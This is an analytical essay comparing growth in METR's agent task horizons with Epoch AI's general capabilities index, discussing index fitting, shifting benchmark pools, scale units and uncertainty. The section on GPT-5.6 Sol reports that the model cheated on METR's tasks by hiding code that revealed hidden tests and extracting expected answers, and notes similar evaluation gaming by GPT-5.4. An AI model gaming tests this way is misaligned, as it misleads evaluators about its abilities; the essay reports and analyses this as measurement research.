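A model's mathematics index estimates how capable we would think it was if we had seen only its mathematics scores. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a general index of 166, a mathematics index of 170 and a software index of 164, according to *Alexander Barry*, Epoch AI's list of publications by the statistician who leads work on the index. Epoch would expect GPT-6 Astra's mathematics scores from a model at 170 and its software scores from a model at 164.

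The same steps can be applied to the first invented example, where the general fit gave the agent benchmark a slope of 0.15 and a difficulty of 140. In year 2 the agent score is 82%, or log-odds of 1.5. With the slope and difficulty fixed, that score implies a capability of 140 + 1.5/0.15 = 150. The general index is also 150, but true agent ability is 160. In year 1 both indices are 140. The agent index would therefore rise 10 points a year, the same as the general index, because the general fit treated the extra agent growth as a steeper slope and every later step keeps that slope fixed.

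Epoch AI warns against reading long-run trends from these indices because its scaling makes them all rise at the same overall pace as the general index. So they aren't evidence that mathematics and software engineering have improved at the same rate.

Domain indexes can still show departures from the overall pace. If one model suddenly gets much better at software, its software index will jump above its general one, because Epoch fits the slopes to many models and a single model barely moves them. The scaling also can't remove differences between families of models. In most generations, Claude models have been above their general index on software. They have tended to fall below it on mathematics, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point. That narrower gap is a real change relative to other companies' models, but it does not show whether mathematics as a whole has moved faster or slower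 than everything else.

Small gaps between a model's indices should be interpreted carefully, though. To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch takes a plausible set of difficulties and slopes, draws a random sample with replacement from the model's scores in the field, and re-estimates the model's capability, typically repeating this 10,000 times. If a model has only two benchmarks in the field, about half of the samples will contain one benchmark counted twice, so the interval can be very wide when the two scores disagree.

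For the cybersecurity index, Epoch first refits the whole general index with 34 extra cybersecurity tests, because the general pool contains almost none, and then freezes the benchmark parameters from that joint fit. The added benchmarks cover the field better, but the slopes still come from the same scores, so a steady difference in growth would disappear here too.

### The pool of benchmarks keeps moving

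Epoch's index includes a growing number of agent benchmarks, whereas the examples so far have assumed that the general factor comes from question answering alone.

The index had 41 inputs in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and 59 by late September, according to Epoch's *Included benchmarks*. Some of the growth came from an effort to track more tests. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch began tracking nine more benchmarks in June, including ones on agentic work, cybersecurity and forecasting, and had added another 13 by early July, seven of which feed the index. The current inputs include MirrorCode, which Epoch developed with METR. It can give a model weeks to rebuild existing programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long.

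Roughly 16 of the 59 benchmarks test agent work, if we define that as taking many actions to finish a task and count games that last many turns. Another 13 are older question tests such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which provide little information about new models because few people still run them. Without those 13, agent benchmarks make up about a third of the pool. The index therefore depends mostly on question answering for a 2023 model and much more on agent work for a 2026 model.

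Epoch's list of inputs to the index now includes "METR Time Horizons" as well. When Epoch launched the index, its staff said they had not included METR's results but might add them later. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* says that Epoch takes the figures directly from METR's analysis. Every input has to be on a scale from 0 to 1, so Epoch must convert the horizons somehow, but its list of inputs does not give the conversion.

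The early finding that five index points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon came from comparing two separate measurements. Today's index includes the horizon, so comparing them partly compares the horizon with itself. The overlap is small for a model with 30 scores, but Epoch accepts models with as few as four, so the horizon could be a quarter of the evidence for some models.

In the invented example, assuming all scores share a common unit, question-answering scores grow 10 points a year and agent scores grow 15. Agent scores therefore grow 5 points a year faster than an index made up only of question-answering tests. If agent tests make up a quarter of the index's weight, the index grows 11.25 points a year and the apparent lead falls to 3.75. If they make up half, the lead is 2.5. A researcher who repeated the comparison as agent tests were added would find a smaller lead,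 even though the models had not changed.

Adding benchmarks can also change the index values of older models, because Epoch AI refits the whole index each time. Epoch notes that a model's value can shift slightly even when its own scores stay the same. Residuals calculated from different editions of the index are therefore not strictly comparable.

Epoch AI has good reasons to keep changing the pool of benchmarks. Its *Interpreting ECI* says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. An index that ignored long agent tasks in 2026 would also leave out much of what developers are trying to improve. But changing the pool makes the index unsuitable for testing whether agent scores have grown faster than general capability.

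### Designs that could reveal a difference

A first step is to estimate the general factor from non-agent benchmarks only, which keeps agent scores, including METR's horizon, out of the measure of general capability. Epoch publishes its code, so others could try this. The main drawback is that the estimate would be less precise. When Ho and colleagues used single benchmarks to predict METR's horizon, the median R² was 0.62, against 0.85 for the full index. Some single benchmarks did better than the index, but none of those shared more than 13 models with METR. A pool of non-agent benchmarks would do better than a single one, but recent models would have few scores on benchmarks that are still hard enough to separate them.

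What remains may also not be general. If developers have trained hard on competition mathematics, a factor based largely on mathematics will have risen quickly as a result, and agents will seem to lag. Kearns included model size in the analysis to separate out specific capabilities, but that isn't practical for the leading closed models because developers rarely disclose their sizes.

Removing agent benchmarks from the factor isn't enough, however. In the first invented example, C came from question answering alone, and the residual trend was still zero. We also need to estimate the agent benchmarks' slopes from something other than the growth we want to test.

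Researchers could estimate each agent benchmark's slope from models released before, say, the end of 2024, hold it fixed, and use it to predict later scores. In the second invented example, the first two years give a slope of 0.10. That slope predicts a gain of 1 logit a year, but the observed gain in the last two years is 2 logits a year. The residual trend is therefore +1 logit a year, without the spurious decline that came from fitting all four years together. In the first example, the same method gives no residual trend, because agent scores were already growing faster in the baseline period. The method can only show whether the difference in growth rates has changed.

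The baseline would be weak in practice because few agent benchmarks existed before 2024, and early models scored close to zero on many of those that did. Near zero, one extra success can change the log-odds a great deal, so the slopes would be uncertain. Any error in a slope would make predictions less accurate the further they extended along the index.

Comparing models of equal general ability but different ages can also show whether agent skill has grown faster. Suppose agent skill rises by 5 points a year on top of general ability in every new model, large or small. A small model released in year 2 with a general ability of 130 would then have an agent ability of 140, while the best model of year 0 had 130 on both. On the agent benchmark from the first example, the old model scores 18% and the new one 38%, but the index predicts the same score for both. The gap is a residual trend of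 0.5 logits a year, which no choice of slope can remove. If agent skill instead depends only on general ability, both models score 18%.

One real pair of this kind is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025, which scored 130.0 and 130.5 in one edition of the index. But the 90% interval for GPT-4.1 nano ran from about 122 to 133, and the two models come from different companies with different strengths. Averaging this out would take many pairs, preferably within one company. Small models also differ from large ones in ways other than age, since developers often train them to imitate a larger model.

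Freezing the pool, so that every model is measured on the same benchmarks, deals with the changing mix but doesn't fix the slopes. It therefore has to be combined with one of the other designs. Saturation also makes a frozen pool sensitive to noise. If a model scores 97% on one run and 98% on the next, the log-odds change by 0.42. That is almost as large as the yearly trend of 0.5 logits in the previous example, so one percentage point of noise could hide a year of real change. A frozen pool also keeps its mistakes. Epoch found errors in 43% of the problems in the original version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3. Without corrections, a model that solved every valid problem would score only about 57% and seem to have stalled. Somebody would also have to pay to run each new model on all the old tests.

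The remaining option is a unit that does not come from AI scores, and human working time is the obvious candidate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied it beyond METR's own tasks, estimating horizons for existing benchmarks in science questions, mathematics contests and software. Most were between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. The horizon on METR's main suite was doubling about every four months, in the middle of that range. Growth rates can differ on a shared scale like this one, and these estimates show no clear lead for agent tasks. But the range, from two to six doublings a year, is too wide to be decisive, and an advantage of 15 to 10 like the one in the invented example could easily be lost in it.

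The comparison also shows that a shared unit does not guarantee a clean test. As of March 2025, time horizons for operating a computer were about 50 times shorter than in the other domains. One possible reason is poor tooling. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. If better software fixed the clicking, the horizon would jump, which would look like fast growth in agent ability.

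Measuring how long people take on tasks is slow and expensive, and a scale based on those times can also change. METR enlarged its task suite when it moved from version 1.0 of its measure to version 1.1, so anyone measuring a trend over a long series has to recalculate it on one version first. Even then, an hour of human work on a science question and an hour on a programming task may not be equally hard for a model, and going from one hour to two may not add the same difficulty in both.

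## Have task horizons grown faster than the general factor since 2024?

METR measures the task horizon in human time, so we can compare its growth with that of Epoch's index. Up to late 2025 the two grew almost in step. Whether the horizon grew faster than the index in 2026 depends on how METR scores models that cheat.

The number of index points per doubling of the horizon shows whether horizons have outpaced general progress. The residual trend is positive if this number falls over time, because each doubling then takes less general progress, and negative if it rises. The number means little by itself because Epoch chose the size of an index point. The test is also slightly less sensitive because Epoch's index now includes METR's horizon and other agent benchmarks.

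### The published growth rates

Epoch AI fits straight lines through the models that set a new record on the index when they came out. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, date from September 2024, and their record has risen by 14 points a year (based on 13 models). The record for non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025 (based on 10 models).

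METR reports growth in task horizons as a doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR used an enlarged suite of 228 tasks to estimate a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. After METR added GPT-5.3 Codex to its chart in February 2026, the news site AIgazine gave a figure of around 123 days.

The index points gained per doubling equal the points gained per year times the doubling time in days, divided by 365.

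| Index growth | Doubling time of the horizon | Index points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year (non-reasoning models, 2023 to 2025) | 207 days (2019 to 2025) | 3.4 |
| 14 points a year (reasoning models, September 2024 to June 2026) | 89 days (2024 to 2025) | 3.4 |
| 14 points a year (the same models) | 123 days (chart of February 2026) | 4.7 |

The top two rows match partly by luck, because they cover different periods. The 207-day figure covers models back to GPT-2, four years before Epoch's line for non-reasoning models begins, and includes some of the faster growth after 2024. The rise from 3.4 to 4.7 is also weak evidence that horizons have slowed. METR's doubling time for all models since 2023 is 131 days, close to AIgazine's 123 days, which may be longer than the 89 days only because it covers a longer period.

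The rate of 14 points a year also omits a jump of nearly five points from the switch to reasoning models. In mid-September 2024, Epoch's line for non-reasoning models stood at about 132.6, and its line for reasoning models began at 137.3. METR's doubling time since 2024 comes from a single line through both kinds of model, so it includes any similar jump in the horizon.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis is a better match. It describes the index as one continuous line that bends in April 2024 and then rises 15.5 points a year until December 2025, nearly the same period as METR's models since 2024. No published rate for the index covers exactly the period since 2023, but the highest score rose from 126.2 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025), or 10.0 points a year. METR gives doubling times for both periods on its old and new task suites.

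| Models released | Index points a year | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 10.0 | 165 days, 4.5 points per doubling | 131 days, 3.6 points per doubling |
| Since 2024 | 15.5 | 109 days, 4.6 points per doubling | 89 days, 3.8 points per doubling |

The number hardly changes between the periods in either suite. Horizon growth sped up after 2024, but growth in the index sped up by about as much, so there is almost no residual trend.

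Changing the task suite affects the result more than changing the period. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the original GPT-4's by 35%. For the same models, each doubling of the horizon now takes about a fifth fewer index points. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Mixing figures from the two suites could therefore produce a positive residual trend through the change in tasks alone.

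Most of the models released since 2023 date from 2024 or later, so the periods in the table overlap and a modest change could go unnoticed. METR's 95% interval for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days, and that uncertainty alone allows anything from 2.9 to 4.4 points per doubling.

### Which series sped up more?

Epoch's finding that growth sped up by 90% for the index but only 40% for the horizon seems to contradict this. If both figures were exact, the index would have gained about a third more points per doubling of the horizon than before, so horizon growth would have slowed relative to the index.

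Epoch AI located the bend in the index using the 17 models that held the record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates and chose 8 April 2024, which left the smallest errors. The index rose 8.3 points a year before that date. On two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters, the bent line scored better than a straight one in about 90% and 80% of resampled datasets, so the speed-up is fairly well supported. Epoch did not test the bent line against a curve that steepens gradually.

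The size of the speed-up is much less certain. Epoch's 90% interval for the index's growth is 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier rate, which includes the task horizon's speed-up of 1.4 times. The interval for the date of the speed-up is March 2023 to August 2024.

The 40% is probably also too low, because Epoch used horizons from METR's old suite. The new suite makes growth since 2024 about 23% faster but leaves the doubling time over the whole series at 196 days, so a rerun would probably find a larger acceleration. The "before" periods also differ, since the index series begins at the end of 2021 and METR's horizons go back to GPT-2 in 2019. The gap between 90% and 40% is therefore poor evidence that agents have lagged.

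### Joining the two series model by model

Comparing individual models avoids the problem of mismatched periods. The table below gives each model's index from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 and its 50% horizon from METR's new suite.

The horizons come from two editions of METR's data. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized steep curves, which made the fitted curves too shallow and tended to raise the horizons of the strongest models and lower those of the weakest. METR (2026) corrected this mistake, which reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The values for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are corrected ones from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that uses METR's public data file. The values for GPT-5 and the four older models come from METR's January 2026 table, before the correction. The correction cut Opus 4.5's horizon by about 8%, from 5.3 to 4.9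 hours, and had less effect on earlier models.

| Model (release) | Index | 50% horizon (95% interval) | Horizon expected from the index | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9 min) | baseline | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 141.8 | 60 min (32–106 min) | 52 min | +0.2 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 147.1 | 121 min (74–201 min) | 129 min | −0.1 |
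| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 143.0 | 101 min (58–170 min) | 64 min | +0.7 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | 3.6 h (2.0–8.0 h) | baseline | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 150.0 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4 h) | 3.5 h | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 155.0 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6 h) | 8.4 h | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 161.1 | 11.3 h (5–40 h), cheating counted as failure | 24 h | −1.1 |

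The expected horizons come from a line through GPT-4 and GPT-5. Between those two models, the index rose 23.8 points and the horizon doubled 5.9 times, or 4.0 points per doubling. The frozen-slope design from the previous section applies this fixed rate to later models. The last column gives the agent residual in doublings of the horizon. The line is drawn through two points rather than fitted by regression, and it crosses the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where doublings are easier. The expected values are meant for spotting change, and a different pair of models would shift them all.

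The change from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 looks like a clear departure from the earlier trend. The index rose 5.0 points while the horizon doubled 1.7 times, or 2.8 points per doubling, so the horizon grew about 40% faster per index point than it had between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Mixing the two editions of METR's data makes little difference. If the correction had lowered GPT-5's horizon by 8% too, the rates would be 4.1 points per doubling from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 2.7 from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6.

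The uncertainty in Opus 4.6's horizon matters far more. The rate since GPT-5 would be 8.7 points per doubling at the bottom of its interval (5.3 hours) and 1.2 at the top (60.6 hours). Because 4.0 lies between these rates, the residual trend could be positive or negative.

The result also depends heavily on a handful of tasks. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and most models do about equally well with or without them. But according to METR, excluding them reduces Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. On one of these, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time.

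Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The gains probably reflect Opus 4.6's real skill at a kind of optimisation problem. On the private tasks alone, however, the rate from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 is about 4.9 points per doubling, assuming that GPT-5's horizon barely changes, so the departure is in the opposite direction.

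GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 also come from different developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Every Claude model in the table lies above the line, possibly because the two developers train their models differently. Comparing Claude models only with each other removes this difference. The rate is 3.7 points per doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 and 4.2 from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, both close to the 4.0 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The Claude residual is fairly large but shows no upward trend. It was +0.7 in May 2025 and +0.5 in both November 2025 and February 2026.

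### Three horizons for one model

The most recent row of the table is the least reliable. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

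METR's standard method is to count a cheating attempt as a failure. METR also calculated the horizon with cheating attempts counted as successes and with them left out. The residual trend since GPT-5 is positive or negative depending on which of the three methods we use.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon (95% interval) | Index points per doubling since GPT-5 | Gap from the expected 24 h, in doublings |
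|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 h (5–40 h) | 6.6 | −1.1 |
| Left out | 71 h (13–11,400 h) | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Counted as successes | over 270 h | under 1.8 | over +3.4 |

If cheating counts as failure, the task horizon did not grow between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although the index rose six points. If cheating is excluded, horizons have grown about 1.5 times as fast per index point as they did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

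The standard rule is the most consistent choice, because METR applies it to other models too. But it gives a model no credit for a task it cheated on, even if it could have solved the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting cheating as success may make the estimate too high, because reading the hidden tests is little evidence that a model can do the work they check.

Excluding the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a horizon of this length. The 71-hour estimate then depends on extending the fitted curve far beyond the remaining tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

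METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It believes GPT-5.6 Sol is not significantly better at software and research than other leading models, which makes 270 hours implausible. It bases this belief partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. We are testing whether that trend has continued, so METR's judgement can't count as independent evidence that it has.

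OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.

Even the two lower estimates do not exclude a residual of zero. GPT-5.6 Sol's index has a 90% interval of 158.7 to 164.4, which puts its expected horizon between 16 and 43 hours. The intervals for the 11.3-hour and 71-hour estimates both overlap this range.

The same problem arose with GPT-5.4 before GPT-5.6 Sol. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that GPT-5.4 had a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if its exploits counted. The article is a secondary source labeled "AI-Generated", so its figures should be treated with some caution. The line through GPT-4 and GPT-5 gives 10.9 hours at GPT-5.4's index of 156.5. The reported horizon is 0.9 doublings below the line under the standard rule and 0.2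 doublings above it with the exploits counted.

GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a horizon of 5.9 hours against an expected 6.3, a residual of only −0.1. Under the standard rule, OpenAI's models have drifted below the line since GPT-5. Some of that drift probably comes from a change in how often the models cheat, because each detected exploit counts as a failure on a task the model might otherwise have completed. More cheating would lower the residuals on METR's tasks over time even if the models' ability to do long tasks had kept pace with their other abilities.

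### Can the index predict a horizon?

A stable link between the two series would let someone who knows only a model's index predict its horizon. Ho and colleagues tested this in late 2025. They had both numbers for roughly 26 models, chose about 60% of these at random, fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and checked it on the remaining 40%. This is the fit with an R² of 0.85 that an earlier section mentioned. The result was

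horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

where C is capability on the scale they used before Epoch rescaled it. The horizon doubles each time C rises by ln(2)/3.69, or 0.19. On that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so a unit of C equals about 24 index points and a doubling takes about 4.5 points. That agrees well with the 4.5 and 4.6 that the growth rates give on METR's old suite, which supplied the horizons for the fit.

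The index predicted task horizons better than some benchmarks that look more relevant. GPQA alone gave an R² of 0.75. SWE-bench Verified gave a negative R², meaning that it predicted horizons worse than guessing the average, which is surprising because it and METR's suite both consist largely of software work. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a measured horizon.

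An R² of 0.85 is limited evidence about growth. The check used only about ten models, chosen at random, so most of them would have been released between models used in the fit. The test therefore mainly shows that the line can predict models within the period it was fitted to. If there were a residual trend, the errors would grow for models released after the fit.

METR has since measured several such models. The table shows the results of applying the formula to them, using their current index values converted back to the old scale. The conversion is approximate because Epoch has refitted the index several times.

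| Model | Horizon from the formula | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.0 h | 4.9 h |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.0 h | 5.9 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.5 h | 12.0 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.7 h | 11.3 h, 71 h or over 270 h |

The first three models all have longer horizons than the formula predicts, by factors of 1.2 to 1.8. The change of suite again explains part of this. The formula predicts 3.0 hours for GPT-5, and the same model scored 2.3 hours on the old suite and 3.6 on the new one. GPT-5.2 exceeds its prediction by a factor of 1.2, as GPT-5 does on the new suite. The remaining excess comes from the two Claude models. GPT-5.6 Sol could be above or below its prediction.

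A forecast posted online in February 2026 is a stricter test, because it came before METR published horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. The forecaster added four recent benchmarks to Epoch's data, including ARC-AGI-2 and Terminal-Bench 2.0, and refitted the index on ten benchmarks of agent work or hard reasoning. The forecaster then fitted a regression to predict horizons from the index, using eight models released in 2025 that METR had measured and giving more weight to the strongest ones.

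The regression put Opus 4.6 far ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex. The forecaster distrusted this gap because it came mostly from a very high score on ARC-AGI-2, and developers tend to publish favorable scores. The forecaster guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex. Followers on social media had guessed 7.9 and 8.7 hours, respectively.

Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores. Adding it changed the estimated difficulty of two benchmarks enough to move GPT-5.3 Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro took a large lead, with an estimated task horizon of 11 hours.

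METR's measurements differed considerably from the forecasts. AIgazine reported about 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex, a figure from before the March correction. Metavert gives 12.0 hours for Opus 4.6 and about six for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The forecast for Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly twice the measurement, the forecast for Opus 4.6 was about a quarter too low, and the refit ranked the three models in the wrong order.

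The forecast of 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 lies well inside METR's interval, which is very wide. The forecast also relied heavily on agent benchmarks, so it was not a pure test of the general factor. Still, its errors show that an index can miss a single model's horizon by close to a full doubling, while the residuals of the Claude models in the joined table are only about half a doubling. Detecting a trend in residuals of that size would take many more models than METR has measured since GPT-5.

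### The series since May 2026

METR has mostly stopped adding models to the chart. The last entry in its update log is from 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and the warning about values above 16 hours. Metavert found no later entry as of 6 October, and Nguyen and Fithian, also writing in October, say the plot ended with Mythos. METR published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol separately. Epoch's 1 September data has no index value for Mythos Preview, so the table omits that model.

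Epoch AI's index has kept rising. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September, almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models. The models that set the index's last three records before September, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, do not appear in METR's log.

At 4.0 points per doubling, a model passes METR's 16-hour limit at an index of about 159, and GPT-5.5 Pro raised Epoch's record above that in April 2026. At the same rate, GPT-6 Astra would have a horizon of about 57 hours. METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so even if METR tested GPT-6 Astra, the results could not show whether its horizon had kept up with its index.

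## How much of the difference comes from the units of the horizon scale?

Counting index points per doubling of the task horizon assumes that every doubling represents the same amount of progress, and that every index point does too. If either scale is uneven, agent performance can seem to grow faster or slower than general capability only because of the units.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) gives an extreme example. The task horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. In minutes, that increase was larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5, but it was 1.3 doublings, about what the five-point rise in the index predicts.

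Lewis also gives a good reason to count in doublings. The time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty for them, and a less able person takes longer by a constant factor. If so, the logarithm of human time roughly measures difficulty, and equal gains in ability produce equal numbers of doublings. But some doublings could still represent larger gains in ability than others.

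### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time a task gets twice as long. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their re-analysis of METR's data, which covers 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their first statistical model, Model 1, is

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·f(log₂(t))

Here α is the AI system's ability, and β is a slope that all the systems share. The function f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI, is a spline (a smooth curve made of joined pieces). The only restriction on its shape is that it never decreases. If the fitted f were a straight line, it would match METR's assumption.

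The relationship between task length and difficulty for AI systems is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder than shorter ones. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Model 2 also gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around f, and lets tasks from the same family resemble each other. It accounts for an AI system's tendency to get the same result on repeated attempts at a task. If those attempts were independent, they would all have the same outcome about 60% of the time. They actually do so 83% of the time, so eight attempts provide much less information than eight independent tests would.

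To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in twelve ways. METR's curve with one shared slope did better than METR's standard version on eleven of the twelve, and Models 1 and 2 both did better than the shared-slope curve on all twelve. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Models 1 and 2 change the horizon estimates for these systems substantially, in some cases to values outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

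A flat stretch, where difficulty rises little as tasks get longer, could distort a comparison with the index. Suppose, as an invented example, that each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds only a quarter of a unit. Suppose also that agent ability rises by one unit, and the index by four points, every four months. The horizon then takes about four months to go from 2 to 30 minutes, which is nearly four doublings, and another four months to go from 30 minutes to an hour. The index gains about one point per doubling in the first period and four in the second. Judged by the horizon, agents seem to improve quickly relative to general capability and then slow down sharply, although agent ability and the index both rose at a constant rate throughout.

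Real frontier models stayed inside this stretch for nearly all of 2024. METR put the horizon at about 4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, about 20 minutes for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The horizon doubled 6.3 times from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5, and nearly half of those doublings (2.9) were below 30 minutes. METR's growth rate since 2024 therefore combines about a year inside the flat stretch with a year above it.

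I think this only slightly weakens the comparison with the index, because the flat stretch barely shows up in METR's published horizons.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these abilities match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR fits a straight line to each system's results on the whole suite, so the short flat stretch hardly affects the line. METR's figures are therefore questionable as hours of human work in the 2-to-30-minute range, but they are good measures of ability on METR's tasks, which is what a comparison with the index requires.

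The models in the previous section allow a rough check, though each horizon is uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly inside the flat stretch, the index rose 15.6 points while METR's horizon doubled 4.1 times, or 3.8 points per doubling. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, entirely above the stretch, the index rose 4.5 points per doubling. If METR's doublings inside the stretch had taken only a quarter as many index points as the others, the first rate would have been about 2. But anyone who replaced METR's horizons with those from Model 2 would have to convert them back to difficulty before comparing them with the index. Otherwise, the change in units would create an apparent burst of agent progress in 2024.

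### A straight line through the same tasks

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) assume that the logarithm of human time is linear in difficulty across the whole range. They fitted an IRT model to results on METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, which gave every task a difficulty and a slope. They then fitted a straight line to log human time against difficulty on METR's tasks. The line has an R² of 0.81, and each additional unit of difficulty multiplies human time by about 2.26.

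A straight line can have an R² of 0.81 over the whole range of task lengths and still be wrong in the flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes. METR's tasks range over a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings, and the flat stretch covers fewer than four of them. Nguyen and Fithian's test on held-out tasks is better evidence about the shape because it compared a straight line with a flexible curve.

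The argument in *BRIDGE* that ability is linear in the logarithm of the horizon is also partly circular. Liu and colleagues infer this line from two premises, that ability rises steadily with time and that METR's horizon grows exponentially with time. They then use the line to estimate horizons, find that these double about every six months, and treat this as independent support for METR's trend. But they had already used that trend to justify the line, and METR's human completion times to calibrate it.

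The line transfers reasonably well to tasks it was not fitted to. On Cybench, a set of computer security challenges, its estimates for 92% of tasks were within a factor of two of the time people actually took. It therefore seems good enough for estimating how long a task is, but not for deciding whether a doubling in 2024 represented as much progress as one in 2025.

### Are index points equal?

Epoch AI calls its index linear, so equal gains should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch's formula builds this in, because a ten-point gain adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on a given benchmark from any starting level.

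Lewis objects that the formula creates the equal steps and the data do not confirm them. Ho and colleagues tried replacing their S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the S-shaped curve. Going from 73% to 96% is the same gain as going from 50% to 73% on the straight line, but more than twice that gain on the S-shaped curve. Lewis considers this a minor problem for the overall picture, because even a plot of the models' rank order would look much the same.

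His more serious objection is that the tests change along with the models, because benchmark designers try to separate the best models of the day. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, as did models trained to reason. Lewis found that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. If the index now favours skills that recent models happen to have, some of its acceleration in 2024 comes from the change in tests.

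He suspects that METR's suite also joins two kinds of task. Its shortest tasks are mostly single software actions, while most of the longer ones come from HCAST, a set of software tasks that need many steps. Small differences in reliability matter more when a task has many steps. A model that completes each step 95% of the time finishes a ten-step task 60% of the time, while one that completes each step 98% of the time finishes it 82% of the time. HCAST should therefore separate models more sharply, and steady progress would appear to speed up as models moved on to it. Lewis finds that the acceleration begins at about the point where the single-action tasks run out. On this account, the index and the horizon sped up together in 2024 because both switched to tests that separate models more sharply, so their agreement is not independent confirmation that progress accelerated.

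The estimated 90% speed-up in the index relies partly on values from before 2023, which Epoch advises treating with caution in *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. But Epoch's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* used only data from 2023 onward and still found a speed-up in three of four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Lewis takes this as support for his view because a single benchmark with a shallow slope has no join between old and new tests, but one benchmark is weak evidence.

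Lewis acknowledges that his explanation is unproven. Newer benchmarks would also have steeper slopes if they really were sharper and Epoch's model allowed for this correctly. Older benchmarks may have shallow slopes because most recent models score near the maximum on them. He did not refit the index separately on older and newer benchmarks, and that test would be noisy because the scores are so sparse.

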